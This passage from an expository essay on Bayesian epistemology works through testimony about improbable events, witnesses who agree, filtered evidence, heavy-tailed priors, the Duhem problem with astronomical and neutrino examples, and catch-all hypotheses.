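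Earman thinks that whether Hume was right to distrust religious witnesses depends on the details of each case. Witnesses determined to keep false miracles out of their religion might seldom be deceived. Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, calls Earman's attack on Hume's essay "abusive and merciless". Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, says that both the interpretation and the assessment of Hume's argument are highly controversial.

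### Lottery tickets and white balls

Richard Price, who published Bayes's work on probability after Bayes died, replied to Hume in 1767, pointing out that people constantly believe, on slight testimony, reports of events that were extremely improbable beforehand. Newspaper reports of lottery results are the standard example. The philosopher Victor Reppert observes that, on a literal reading of Hume's theory, nobody should believe the *Arizona Republic* if it reported that he had won the lottery, because the paper makes mistakes more often than he wins lotteries.

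Price concluded that if a witness is right nine times in ten and has no wish to deceive, any event the witness reports is 90 per cent probable, however improbable it was before the report. Two problems that Laplace posed show that this is correct for some reports and badly wrong for others.

In *Concerning the Probabilities of Testimonies*, Laplace imagines that someone draws a number from an urn containing a thousand of them, and a witness announces number 79. Suppose that the witness is wrong one time in ten and that no wrong number is more likely than another. The probability that 79 came up and the witness correctly announced it is 1/1,000 × 0.9, or 0.0009. The probability that another number came up and the witness announced 79 is:

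999/1,000 × 0.1 × 1/999 = 0.0001

The odds are 9:1 that the witness is right, as Price said. A mistaken or lying witness had 999 wrong numbers to choose from and would have picked 79 only one time in 999. With a million tickets, the prior probability of 79 would be a thousand times smaller, but so would the probability of a false report of 79, and the probability that the witness is right would still be 90 per cent.

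This changes if the witness has what Laplace calls "some interest in choosing 79", such as a bet on that number. Suppose the witness lies one time in ten, always by saying that 79 came up. The probability of a false report of 79 is now 0.0999, against 0.001 for a true one, so the probability that 79 was drawn, given the announcement, is only about 1 per cent.

Laplace, in *De la probabilité des témoignages*, also considers an urn with one white ball and many black ones. A witness announces that someone has drawn the white ball. If there are 999 black balls and the witness mistakes the colour one time in ten, the probability of a true report of white is 0.0009 and that of a false one is 0.0999. Earman calculates that, given the report, the probability that the ball is white is 1/112. The witness has no wish to deceive, so Price was wrong to think that only deceit could make the prior matter.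 It matters here because a witness who mistakes the colour of a black ball can only report white. Adding more black balls therefore makes white less probable without making false reports of it any rarer.

So a tiny prior is a reason to doubt a report only if it is small compared with the probability of that particular false report. A newspaper that prints the wrong winner could have printed any of millions of names, so readers can trust it when it prints Reppert's. A friend's announcement that he has won is less trustworthy. If his chance of winning was one in ten million, and one friend in ten thousand would make the announcement as a joke, the probability that he has won is about one in a thousand. The thirteen spades in the earlier bridge story are similar, since a hoaxer would be far more likely to invent that hand than an ordinary one.

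Earman thinks miracles can fall on either side of this distinction. If the only alternative to a man walking on water is an empty lake, the case is like the urn. But there may be many alternatives that would look different to an observer, such as a man hanging from a balloon by invisible wires, and then the case is more like the lottery. In cases like the urn, for any fallible witness there is some story too improbable to believe on that witness's word. But a sufficiently reliable witness could make any story with a prior above zero believable.

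### Witnesses who agree

An anonymous essay of 1699, which Earman discusses, gave a formula for combining witnesses. If each gives an assurance a that something happened, N together give an assurance of 1 − (1 − a)^N. The formula ignores the prior. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 50 per cent, and the testimony of either of two independent witnesses alone would lower the probability to 10 per cent. Their combined testimony should lower it to about 1 per cent, but the formula gives 19 per cent.

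Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), use a model in which the reasoner is unsure whether each source is reliable. A reliable source reports a claim if and only if it is true. An unreliable one reports it with some fixed probability a, whether or not it is true. If r is the prior probability that a source is reliable, a report has the likelihood ratio:

P(report | true) / P(report | false) = [r + (1 − r)a] / [(1 − r)a]

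If the source has a probability r of 0.5 of being reliable, and unreliable sources make the claim at a rate a of 0.1, the likelihood ratio is 11. One such report raises the probability of a one-in-a-million claim to about one in 91,000. It also lowers the probability that the source is reliable from 50 per cent to about one in 100,000. In this model a report lowers trust in its source whenever the claim's prior is below a. The same reasoning applies to a thermometer that may be broken.

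If the sources are independent, their reports accumulate as the astronauts' reports of green cheese did, and six matching reports raise the claim's probability to 64 per cent. The probability that any given witness is reliable also recovers, to about 58 per cent, which is higher than at the start.

Agreement is especially strong evidence when unreliable witnesses would be unlikely to give the same answer. Suppose two witnesses independently name the same winning ticket, and each is equally likely to be reliable or to pick a ticket at random. With ten tickets, the probability that they are right is 93 per cent; with a thousand, it is 99.9 per cent. A larger lottery makes any particular ticket less likely to win, but it reduces the chance that two guessers would both name that ticket even more.

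All of this assumes that the witnesses report independently. If seven of them are only repeating what the eighth told them, their eight reports together have a likelihood ratio of 11, and the claim's probability stays at one in 91,000. The witnesses might also have conspired. If there is a one in a thousand chance that they would all tell the story even if it were false, no number of them can multiply the odds by more than a thousand, so a claim that began at one in a million can't get above about one in a thousand.

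The same arithmetic shows what it would take to persuade Jaynes of telepathy. Suppose a laboratory has a one in 500 chance of reporting success through error or fraud, and would certainly report success if telepathy were real. If four laboratories independently reported success, prior odds of ten billion to one against telepathy would become odds of about 6:1 in favour. But the calculation would not apply if all four used the same badly shuffled cards, or if other laboratories had failed and not reported it.

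### How one report can drive people apart

Jaynes showed in his chapter *Queer uses for probability theory* (2012) that two people who both follow Bayes' rule can end up further apart in their beliefs after reading the same report, because they may disagree about how far to trust its source.

Suppose a state broadcaster announces that a minister is in good health. Before the announcement, two listeners each thought it 50 per cent probable that the minister was well. The first trusts the broadcaster and thinks it would make the announcement with probability 0.6 if the minister were well and 0.1 if the minister were ill. The second thinks the broadcaster mentions a minister's health mainly when there is something to hide, and puts these probabilities at 0.1 if the minister were well and 0.4 if ill. If both apply Bayes' rule correctly, the first listener's probability that the minister is well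 rises to 86 per cent and the second's falls to 20 per cent.

Lindley's point that suitable data will bring two people to agree holds when both assign those data the same probability under each hypothesis. These listeners don't, so more announcements could push them further apart. They need evidence about the broadcaster, such as seeing the minister in person after several announcements.

Jaynes traces the idea to Laplace, who wrote that people who tell of miracles often reduce the belief they want to inspire in educated listeners, while increasing it in uneducated ones. A story lowers a listener's belief in the miracle itself only if the listener thinks the story is more likely to be told if the miracle had not happened than if it had. More often, listeners lose trust in the storyteller and their belief in the miracle hardly changes. Jaynes adds that educated people are sometimes wrong,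 as they were about meteorites, and that people who reason correctly can disbelieve someone who is telling the truth.

### Honest speakers who choose what to say

A speaker can also mislead without saying anything false. If Mrs Stewart's experimenters had reported only her good days, every score they published could have been accurate. A subject who guesses throughout 20 sessions has a 64 per cent chance of getting, at least once, a score that guessing produces in only one session in 20.

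The usual Bayesian remedy is to update on the fact that the speaker *said* X, not just on X. This requires forming a view of how the speaker decides what to say. Abram Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that this can be impossible for any computer, even when the speaker is honest and easy to predict from one statement to the next.

Demski's theorem is that a Bayesian listener cannot meet all of these conditions at once:

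- The listener gives some probability to the speaker working through any list of statements that a computer program could generate.
- The listener is sure that whatever the speaker claims is true.
- The listener never gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to more than 1.
- A computer could calculate all the listener's probabilities.

The proof uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A program can list all of its theorems, so by the first condition the listener gives some probability to the speaker reciting this list. If the speaker keeps stating theorems in the expected order, that probability will eventually exceed one half. The listener then gives a probability above one half to the speaker eventually stating any given theorem. Since the listener believes whatever the speaker says, every theorem must already have a probability above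 one half, and by the third condition every statement that the axioms refute must have a probability below one half.

A computer that could calculate these probabilities could therefore tell theorems from refutable statements. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for every such statement. Demski offers the argument as a sketch and notes that the first condition may need to be slightly stronger.

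One objection is that nobody should be completely sure that a speaker is honest. Demski answers that the difficulty returns if the listener gives perfect honesty any positive probability, because the listener's beliefs *conditional on honesty* then can't be computed. A listener who can't conceive of perfect honesty avoids the difficulty. Demski compares this way out to the view that zero is not a valid probability and doesn't find it appealing, but admits having no strong argument against it.

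One commenter on the post thinks the problem is the assumption that everything the speaker will *ever* say is true. It might be feasible to assume this only of what the speaker says within the next thousand steps. Another argues that honesty doesn't matter, since the listener has to know now everything a program will eventually output. Demski replies that a Bayesian who believes a hypothesis cannot put off believing its consequences, because the hypothesis implies them immediately.

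The theorem doesn't show that people should stop asking why a speaker told them something. Demski still finds the usual method compelling in practice and has no everyday example in which it fails.

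## Which gives way when a trusted belief and a measurement clash?

An instrument can mislead a reasoner even when nobody intends to deceive. When a reading is far from what a well-supported belief implies, the reasoner has to decide how much of the gap comes from the instrument and how much from the belief, and the most common statistical model handles this badly.

### Splitting the difference

Suppose a reasoner's prior for some quantity is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the instrument's errors are also normal, with variance 1. The instrument reads 10. If m and v are the mean and variance of the prior, x is the reading and s is the variance of the errors, the posterior is normal too, with:

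mean = (m/v + x/s) / (1/v + 1/s)

variance = 1 / (1/v + 1/s)

The posterior mean is 5 and the posterior variance is 1/2. The reasoner now gives 95 per cent probability to the range from 3.6 to 6.4, although 5 is five standard deviations above their prior mean and five below the instrument's reading. The formula for the variance doesn't contain x, so they are exactly as confident as they would have been after a reading of 0, even though a reading this far out had a probability of only about 1.5 in a trillion under their model.

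The compromise comes from the thin tails of the normal distribution. If the true value is 5, the belief and the instrument are both off by 5. If it is 0, the belief is exactly right and the instrument is off by 10. Two errors of 5 are about 70 billion times as probable as one of 10 and one of 0, so the posterior is centered near 5, where both sources are badly wrong.

### Heavier tails

Student's t distribution resembles the normal distribution near the centre but makes large deviations much more likely. With three degrees of freedom, its density far from the centre falls roughly as the fourth power of the distance. At a distance of 10, the density is about 3 × 10^-4, compared with 8 × 10^-23 for the normal. The table gives the posterior mean when the reasoner uses this t distribution for either the errors or the prior and a normal distribution for the other.

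| Reading | Both normal | t errors, normal prior | t prior, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 4.17 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.41 | 9.59 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 | 99.96 |

If the reasoner assumes that measurement errors follow a t distribution, a reading of 5 moves them less than a reading of 3, and a reading of 100 hardly moves them at all. If the prior follows a t distribution instead, they drop the belief and adopt the reading.

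Dawid (1973) and O'Hagan (1979) proved theorems about this behaviour. *Bayesian robustness modeling using regularly varying distributions* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006) describes them as giving sufficient conditions for a reasoner to reject either the conflicting data or the prior in favour of the other. Roughly, the reasoner rejects the source with the sufficiently heavier tail. If the errors have a t distribution and the prior is normal, the posterior returns to the prior as the reading goes to infinity, because the likelihood becomes flat over the values the reasoner thought plausible. A reading of 100 favours a true value of 1 over 0 by 1.04 to 1 if the errors have this t distribution, and by about 10^43 to 1 if they are normal.

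If the prior and the measurement errors both have t distributions, neither the belief nor the measurement gives way. With a prior centered on 0 and a reading of 10, the posterior has one peak near 0 and another near 10, each nearly seven times as high as the density at 5. The reasoner knows that one source is probably wrong but not which. A second reading of 10 would make the peak near 10 about 900 times as high as the one near 0, if the two readings don't share a fault.

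George Box and George Tiao proposed a different model in 1968. Most readings have normal errors, but each reading has a small chance of being a "bad value", whose error comes from a much wider normal distribution. Suppose 5 per cent of readings are bad and their errors have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1. With the same normal prior as before, a reading of 3 has a 6 per cent probability of being bad, and a reading of 5 has a 77 per cent probability. A reading of 10 is almost certainly bad, so it leaves the posterior mean at 0.1.

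This amounts to giving each reading its own hypothesis about its source, with a probability the reasoner can inspect. But the wide distribution is also normal, so the same problem recurs with more extreme readings. A reading of 1,000 gives a posterior mean of 9.9, which again neither the prior belief nor the measurement supports.

The model was also hard to compute. Each of n readings may be good or bad, so there are 2^n combinations, or more than a billion for 30 readings. Verdinelli and Wasserman (1991) quote a 1980 complaint that such models worked only for small samples unless the statistician allowed at most two outliers. They show how random sampling removes this difficulty.

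Proofs like Dawid's and O'Hagan's don't yet cover much of what statisticians do. O'Hagan and Pericchi reviewed the results in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (2012) and found none for models as complex as those in routine use. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) gives an accessible proof for regression, and Pia and Vanhatalo study models of counts in *On Asymptotic Outlier Rejection in Bayesian Mixed Poisson Regression Models* (2026).

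A more basic limitation is that the reasoner must choose the tails before the clash. A reasoner who gives the errors a heavy tail assumes that the instrument is sometimes badly wrong, and one who gives the prior a heavy tail assumes the same about the belief. Such failures are rare, so there is seldom much data to support either choice. *Sampling inference, Bayes' inference, and robustness in the advancement of learning* (Box, 1980) also reviews checks for noticing bad values.

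### Which assumption failed?

The trusted belief is often a scientific theory, and a theory rarely predicts a reading by itself. To predict where a planet will appear, an astronomer needs Newton's law of gravitation, plus a list of the other bodies pulling on the planet and some assumptions about the telescope. Philosophers call these extra premises *auxiliary hypotheses*.

If the planet turns up somewhere else, at least one premise is false, but the failure doesn't identify which. *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (Mayo, 1996) quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem making this point. Duhem wrote that a physicist who blames one proposition implicitly accepts all the others, and the conclusion is only as good as the physicist's confidence in them. The philosopher W. V. Quine went further and held that hypotheses face observation "as a corporate body". Gershman (2019) notes the worrying consequence that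 anyone could protect any theory for ever by changing the auxiliary hypotheses.

A reasoner who supplies enough probabilities can use Bayes' rule to assign blame for the clash. The standard example is Jon Dorling's, published in 1979 and restated in his *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). Astronomers knew that the moon appeared to be speeding up very gradually, and Laplace calculated that Newton's theory predicted the observed rate. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, and the corrected prediction disagreed with the observations.

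The prediction also relied on the auxiliary hypothesis that tidal friction and other influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter. If the earth's rotation is slowing, the days get longer, and a moon timed in days seems to accelerate.

Dorling gives Newton's theory a prior of 0.9 and the auxiliary a prior of 0.6, and treats them as independent. If both are true, the observed rate is impossible. If the auxiliary is false, an unknown influence is at work, and Dorling gives it a 1 in 20 chance of producing an effect of the right size and direction. If Newton's theory is false but the auxiliary is true, a rival theory of gravitation has to explain the effect. Most rivals at the time had no more room for a long-term acceleration than Newton's theory did. Dorling estimates that about one fiftieth of the rivals' probability belonged to theories that would give such an effect, with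 the same 1 in 20 chance of getting the size right.

| Newton's theory | Auxiliary | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 1/20 | 89.7% |
| False | True | 0.06 | 1/1,000 | 0.3% |
| False | False | 0.04 | 1/20 | 10.0% |

Newton's theory falls from 90 per cent to 89.7, and the auxiliary from 60 per cent to 0.3.

The same figures explain why astronomers treated Laplace's apparent success as a triumph and Adams's correction as a minor embarrassment. If the theory and auxiliary had jointly entailed the observed rate, as everyone first thought, the observation would have multiplied the odds on Newton's theory by about 30. Because the observation instead refutes their conjunction, it multiplies those odds by 100/103. Dorling argues that Bayes' rule requires such lopsided reactions, which historians and sociologists of science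 had cited as evidence of dogmatism.

Dorling found that the priors matter less than how well the rival theories explain the result, though he had first thought that the auxiliary was rejected only because it started out less probable than Newton's theory. If the priors are reversed, so that Newton's theory starts at 60 per cent and the auxiliary at 90, the auxiliary still falls to 6.7 per cent, while Newton's theory falls only to 56. But if every rival theory could account for the effect, the same reversed priors would leave Newton's theory at 13 per cent and the auxiliary at 78.

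He thinks this is why protecting a theory is often reasonable in physics but seldom in the social sciences, where it is usually easy to find plausible rivals that predicted the awkward result. His example is Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Nearly any competing theory led one to expect that they would rise.

A failed prediction can make a theory more probable. The Einstein–de Haas experiment tested whether magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents, and the measured effect differed from the prediction by a factor of 2. Nobody could find an error in the simple calculation or think of a physical disturbance that would explain the gap. Suppose there was a one in a thousand chance of some unknown complication, and that the observed result was nearly certain if the theory was true and such a complication existed. Then the result had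 a probability of about one in a thousand if the theory was true. If magnetism had nothing to do with circulating currents, the chance of an effect so close to the predicted one might have been one in 100,000, in which case the failed prediction multiplies the odds on the theory by 100. Physicists took the experiment as support, and relativistic quantum mechanics later accounted for the missing factor.

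### A general formula, and its price

Dorling's method needs a likelihood for every combination of theory and auxiliary. Strevens (2012), in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, offers something simpler. Let h be the main hypothesis and a the auxiliary, and suppose that the observation e affects h only by showing that h and a are not both true. Then:

P(h | e) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) P(h)]

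The same formula holds for a by symmetry. Both hypotheses lose probability, and if they are independent, the less probable one loses a larger fraction of its prior probability.

Strevens uses this to separate "glorious" rescues of a theory from "desperate" ones. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted from the known planets. Suppose an astronomer had independent priors of 99 per cent for Newton's theory and 80 per cent for the assumption that there were no further planets. The formula lowers Newton's theory to 95 per cent and the assumption to 4 per cent. Much of the probability that the assumption loses goes to the few replacements that would explain the anomaly, such as a planet in one particular orbit.

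Immanuel Velikovsky made a desperate defence of his belief that giant comets had passed close to the earth in historical times and caused the miracles in the Bible. When critics asked why so few records of these worldwide upheavals survive, he replied that humanity had repressed the memory. If a reader gives the comets a prior probability of 1 per cent and the absence of collective amnesia 95 per cent, the missing records lower the probability of the comets to one in 2,000 and leave that of no amnesia almost unchanged. Velikovsky, with different priors, might have updated just as correctly and rejected the auxiliary assumption that there was no amnesia.

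Strevens's formula doesn't reproduce Dorling's result. With priors of 0.9 for Newton's theory and 0.6 for the auxiliary, it gives posteriors of 78 and 13 per cent, instead of 89.7 and 0.3. The difference comes from Strevens's assumption that e affects the two hypotheses only by refuting their conjunction. The formula holds for both hypotheses only if e is equally probable under each of the three remaining combinations of their truth and falsity. In Dorling's example, e is 50 times as probable under two of these combinations as under the third.

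Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that this idealisation is much stronger than it looks and oversimplifies Duhem's problem. Their criticism seems right at least for cases like the moon's, which depend on how poorly the rivals do. Strevens concedes that someone who decides informally that all the evidence against h comes through the failed conjunction may already be assuming a way of assigning blame, though he says a longer derivation states the condition more carefully. His formula is safest as a first estimate when nobody can say which surviving combination would have predicted the observation best.

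Mayo rejects the whole approach. Anyone who swaps the probabilities of the theory and the auxiliary can reach the opposite verdict, so in her view the calculation reconstructs a scientist's opinion without justifying it. She also notes that Dorling's prior leaves only 10 per cent for all alternatives to Newton's theory combined, including those nobody had thought of.

On her own account, Mayo judges each hypothesis by whether it has passed a *severe test*, one that it would probably have failed if it were false. The auxiliary about tidal friction had only weak support, so astronomers had no grounds to reject Newton's theory. But in Mayo's view they had no grounds to reject the auxiliary either, until someone produced positive evidence of friction. A posterior of 0.3 per cent for the auxiliary therefore seems too decisive to her.

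Dorling's conclusion is less fragile than this suggests. If half of the rivals could produce the effect, instead of one fiftieth, Newton's theory would still have a posterior of 84 per cent and the auxiliary would have 7 per cent. Mayo is right, though, that a scientist could not end a dispute by announcing these numbers, since colleagues would ask for evidence about the friction. A Bayesian can accept that and use the posterior to decide which evidence to look for first.

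### A missing planet and a loose cable

Urbain Le Verrier calculated the position of the planet that might be disturbing Uranus, and in September 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position, as *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* recounts. An earlier prediction by Adams was about ten degrees off. The extra planet was first proposed to save Newton's theory, but the proposal could be tested, because astronomers could point a telescope at the predicted position and might have found nothing there.

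In September 2011, physicists working on OPERA, a detector under Italy's Gran Sasso mountain, announced that neutrinos from CERN, some 730 kilometres away, had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The discrepancy was about six standard deviations, so chance was a poor explanation, which left an error in either relativity or the timing.

Suppose the prior probability of a serious undetected timing fault is 1 in 20 and that of neutrinos travelling faster than light is one in a million. If both were equally likely to produce a gap of about this size, the odds are 50,000 to 1 in favour of a fault. Measuring more neutrinos can't change those odds, for the same reason that more trials couldn't help Mrs Stewart. Repetition reduces random error but not an error that every measurement shares.

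The fault was an optical cable. The final version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS* (2011) reports that investigations lasting until mid-February 2012 traced a timing difference to a badly connected fibre, which reduced the light reaching the experiment's master clock. According to *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013), this delayed the timing signal by 73 nanoseconds, so the clock ran behind and recorded each arrival too early. A smaller clock error partly offset this. The physicists collected all their data from 2009 to 2011 under these conditions, including data from a first test with short, well-separated bunches of particles, so repeating the measurement carefully reproduced the error.

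Muons from cosmic rays helped to expose the timing error. About twice a week, one travelled almost horizontally through OPERA and then through LVD, a neighbouring detector. *Uncertainties in Constraints from Pair Production on Superluminal Neutrinos* (2012) reports that these muons showed the two detectors' clocks out of step by about 73 nanoseconds from mid-2008 until the end of 2011. ICARUS, another detector in the laboratory, had meanwhile timed seven neutrinos, all at speeds consistent with that of light.

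In May 2012 OPERA repeated the measurement with a corrected system. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS* (2012) reports that the neutrinos' arrival time differed from light's by 0.6 nanoseconds, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.4 and a systematic uncertainty of 3.0. The prior odds gave physicists good reason to suspect a fault in 2011, but they needed the evidence from the muons and the cable, the kind of positive evidence Mayo demands, to show that there was one.

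### Mercury

Le Verrier turned to Mercury with the same method that had led to the discovery of Neptune. Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the sun, slowly moves around the sun. Most of the apparent motion comes from the changing direction of the earth's axis, and the pull of the other planets explains most of the rest. In 1859 Le Verrier found that 38 arcseconds per century, about a hundredth of a degree, remained unexplained. Simon Newcomb raised the figure to 42.95 in 1882.

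Neptune's discovery had strengthened the support for Newton's theory, so an unseen body was again the obvious explanation for the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Le Verrier proposed a planet inside that orbit, which became known as Vulcan. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019) calls it a false alarm. Nobody confirmed a sighting, and *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that a single planet would need 1.6 times Mercury's mass to cause the whole anomaly. Such a planet would have been about as easy to see as Mercury, perhaps since antiquity.

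A failed search for Vulcan should raise the probability that the theory is wrong. An astronomer might begin with odds of 19 to 1 that Vulcan, rather than a flaw in Newton's law, explains the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. If a search would find Vulcan nine times in ten, a failure cuts the odds to 1.9 to 1, and a second independent failure makes a flaw in the law about five times as probable as Vulcan. Real astronomers could resist this conclusion by arguing that the sun's glare might hide a planet from every search, or that a cloud of small bodies might have the same effect as one large one.

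They also lacked a good alternative. As *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) explains, Asaph Hall showed that gravity would produce the anomaly if it weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. But Hall chose that exponent to fit the anomaly, and some other exponent would have fitted any other advance. His exponent therefore deserves only a small share of the prior for altered laws, just as the trick pack made up of whichever card turned up deserves only a small share of the prior for trick packs.

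In 1915, Einstein's general theory of relativity predicted the extra advance of Mercury's perihelion, about 43 arcseconds per century, without any parameter adjusted to fit it. An astronomer using Dorling's method in 1859 would have had to estimate how much of the probability assigned to rivals of Newton's theory belonged to theories that predicted such an advance, though no such theory yet existed.

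## How much probability should be kept for explanations nobody has thought of?

An astronomer in 1859 could not have assigned a prior to general relativity, but could have admitted that the right theory of gravitation might be one nobody had proposed. A Bayesian can represent this possibility with a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the stated hypotheses is true. Adding it makes any list of rival hypotheses complete.

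Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, credits the name "catch-all hypothesis" to the philosopher Abner Shimony. Salmon's example is the nineteenth-century dispute over whether light consists of particles or waves. Nobody could be sure that either theory was right, so a Bayesian also needed a catch-all, the hypothesis that both were false.

Bayesians have disagreed about how large a prior to give the catch-all hypothesis. Shimony, in *Vindication*, asks that every seriously proposed hypothesis get a prior high enough that it could be accepted by the end of an investigation. According to Salmon, Shimony also thought that experience has shown science to be difficult, so the stated hypotheses should have fairly low priors and the catch-all a fairly high one. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, report instead that Shimony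 suggested giving the catch-all no number. The statistician L. J. Savage said in 1962 that its probability was usually "definitely very small". Small and large priors both satisfy Cromwell's rule, which only forbids a prior of zero.

### The missing likelihood

Bayes' rule also requires the probability of the observation given the catch-all. Mayo's blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reprints the discussion in which Savage made his remark. The statistician George Barnard asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else", and answered that we do not know. Savage had already conceded that such probabilities would be particularly vague.

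Salmon explains why. The catch-all is true if any one of countless unstated theories is true, so its likelihood is an average over all of them:

P(x | catch-all) = P(x | T1) P(T1 | catch-all) + P(x | T2) P(T2 | catch-all) + …

Some theories nobody has thought of would make the observation certain, but we can't infer from this how probable the observation is on average across all such theories. To estimate that average likelihood, we would have to guess the future history of science, and Salmon calls it "totally intractable".

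Suppose the stated hypotheses have a total prior of 0.99 and together give the observation a probability of 10^-9, while the catch-all has a prior of 0.01. The middle column of the table shows the catch-all's posterior for several possible likelihoods, and the other columns repeat the calculation with smaller and larger catch-all priors.

| Likelihood under the catch-all | Prior 0.1% | Prior 1% | Prior 10% |
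|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 99.0% | over 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 10^-7 | 9% | 50% | 92% |
| 10^-9 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10^-12 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 9,000 |

With a prior of 1 per cent, the reasoner ends up either almost certain that the right hypothesis is missing or almost certain that it isn't, depending on a likelihood for which they have no evidence. The prior matters too, but people's guesses about it are unlikely to differ by a factor of 100 million, as the likelihoods in the first and last rows do.

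Probability theory requires that a hypothesis's likelihoods for all the possible observations add up to 1, so the catch-all can give a probability of 10^-4 to at most 10,000 of them. Someone who gives the catch-all a likelihood of 1 for whatever has just happened breaks this rule, and will eventually prefer it even to a true hypothesis that doesn't predict every observation with certainty.

If the catch-all's probability is spread evenly over all 60 million sequences of ten die rolls, which may seem neutral, the catch-all makes exactly the same predictions as a fair die. No sequence, not even ten sixes, can then favour it over a fair die. Ten sixes can count in its favour only if the reasoner has decided in advance that the unknown hypotheses make such patterns more likely than a fair die does.

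A reasoner could also leave the likelihood open and work out the range of possible answers. If c is the catch-all's prior and L is the probability that the stated hypotheses together gave the observation, the catch-all's posterior lies between 0 and:

c / [c + (1 − c)L]

With c at 1 per cent and L at one half, the upper limit is 2 per cent, so the catch-all's unknown likelihood hardly matters. If L is instead 10^-9, the upper limit is 99.99999 per cent, and almost any value is possible. The catch-all's likelihood therefore matters most when an observation was nearly impossible under every stated hypothesis.

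### Comparing only the stated hypotheses

Salmon advises leaving the catch-all out of the calculation. With the odds form of Bayes' rule, a scientist can choose between two theories without knowing what a third, unknown theory would predict. Salmon thinks this suits the way scientists work because, as the historian Thomas Kuhn emphasised, they don't completely abandon a theory until they have a rival to replace it.

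Lindley defended a similar position in the 1962 discussion. He held that a posterior is only the probability of a hypothesis given that one of those suggested so far is true, and that if somebody comes up with a brilliant new hypothesis tomorrow, "of course we bring it in". Barnard objected that such probabilities are hard to compare. A statistician might conclude that one penny has a probability of one third of being unbiased, and reach the same figure for a second penny after considering different alternatives. Barnard saw no reason to act the same way in both cases. Lindley said that he would bet at 2 to 1 on either, and Barnard replied that this makes sense only if Lindley knows that the right hypothesis was among those considered. The statistician E. S. Pearson suggested starting out knowing perfectly well that the probabilities are conditional, and then forgetting this on reaching the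 answer.

Savage gave an example of an assumption hidden in a list of hypotheses. A chemist who sets out to measure the melting point of californium has assumed that it has one, but it might turn straight into vapour, or soften gradually like glass. The chemist can still use Bayes' rule to calculate probabilities for the melting point, assuming there is one. But that calculation leaves out the probability that there is no melting point, so it can't show whether the readings are evidence against one.

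The comparison can still rule hypotheses out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* points out that a hypothesis's probability among its stated rivals is an upper bound on its probability when unstated rivals are included. After the ten sixes in the earlier example, the die loaded towards five has a probability below 0.1 per cent, whatever the other hypotheses are. The fair die's 99.9 per cent is also an upper bound, so its probability could be close to zero when unstated rivals are included.

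Salmon describes a real case of this kind. The physicist David Brewster found dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight that had passed through certain gases. A gas blocked light of one precise wavelength but let through light of almost the same wavelength, and neither the wave theory nor the particle theory could explain why. In 1831 Brewster acknowledged the wave theory's unparalleled success but still considered it false. The lines gave physicists little reason to prefer one theory to the other, but Salmon says that, in hindsight, the catch-all was "looking very strong". The explanation involved the structure of atoms, which contributed to the overthrow of classical physics decades later.

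Salmon accepts that his method compares theories and doesn't estimate the chance that any of them will last. That is a serious limitation for someone who has just seen a nearly impossible event, because they need to know whether to keep trusting their list of theories.

Mayo proposes to avoid the catch-all by testing one claim at a time. If an experiment severely rules out a deflection of light below some value, it also rules out every theory that implies such a deflection, including theories nobody has thought of. Michael Lew argues in the comments on the blog post that a Bayesian could do the same with a likelihood function. That seems right, since the deflection must be either below the value or not, so no catch-all is needed. But both Mayo and the Bayesian must assume that the apparatus measures what they think it does.

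### When implausible theories cannot be ignored

Even when the stated hypotheses have nearly all of the prior, a Bayesian cannot always ignore the rest. Fitelson and Thomason (2008) prove this in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, and cite work by Dorling and Strevens, among others, as assuming the opposite.

Their main counterexample is an urn containing 10^15 balls. Someone filled it after flipping a fair coin until it landed heads. If the first head came on the first flip, all the balls but one are labeled A, and the other is labeled Z. If it came on the second flip, all but one are labeled B and the other is again labeled Z, and so on through the alphabet. But if the first head came on the 26th flip, every ball is labeled Z. (If 26 flips produced no heads, the person started again.) Theory A has a prior of about 1/2, theory B about 1/4 and theory Z about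 1.5 × 10^-8.

You draw a ball at random, and it is a Z. That draw had a probability of 10^-15 under each of the first 25 theories and was certain under theory Z. Theory Z is now almost certainly true, and the probability of theory A has fallen to about 3 × 10^-8. Anyone who had left out the last three theories, which had a combined prior of about one in ten million, would still give theory A a probability of 1/2, about 15 million times too high.

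Lindley's bound on the effect of neglected hypotheses doesn't help here, because the Z ball favours one of them. Leaving out the three neglected theories changes the predictive probability by only about 10^-8, but the Z ball's probability under the remaining theories was 10^-15, so the error is far larger than the probability itself.

Fitelson and Thomason conclude that a reasoner can safely ignore improbable theories only if at least one of these conditions holds:

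- At least one of the theories included in the calculation made the observation reasonably probable.
- Every theory left out made the observation fairly improbable.

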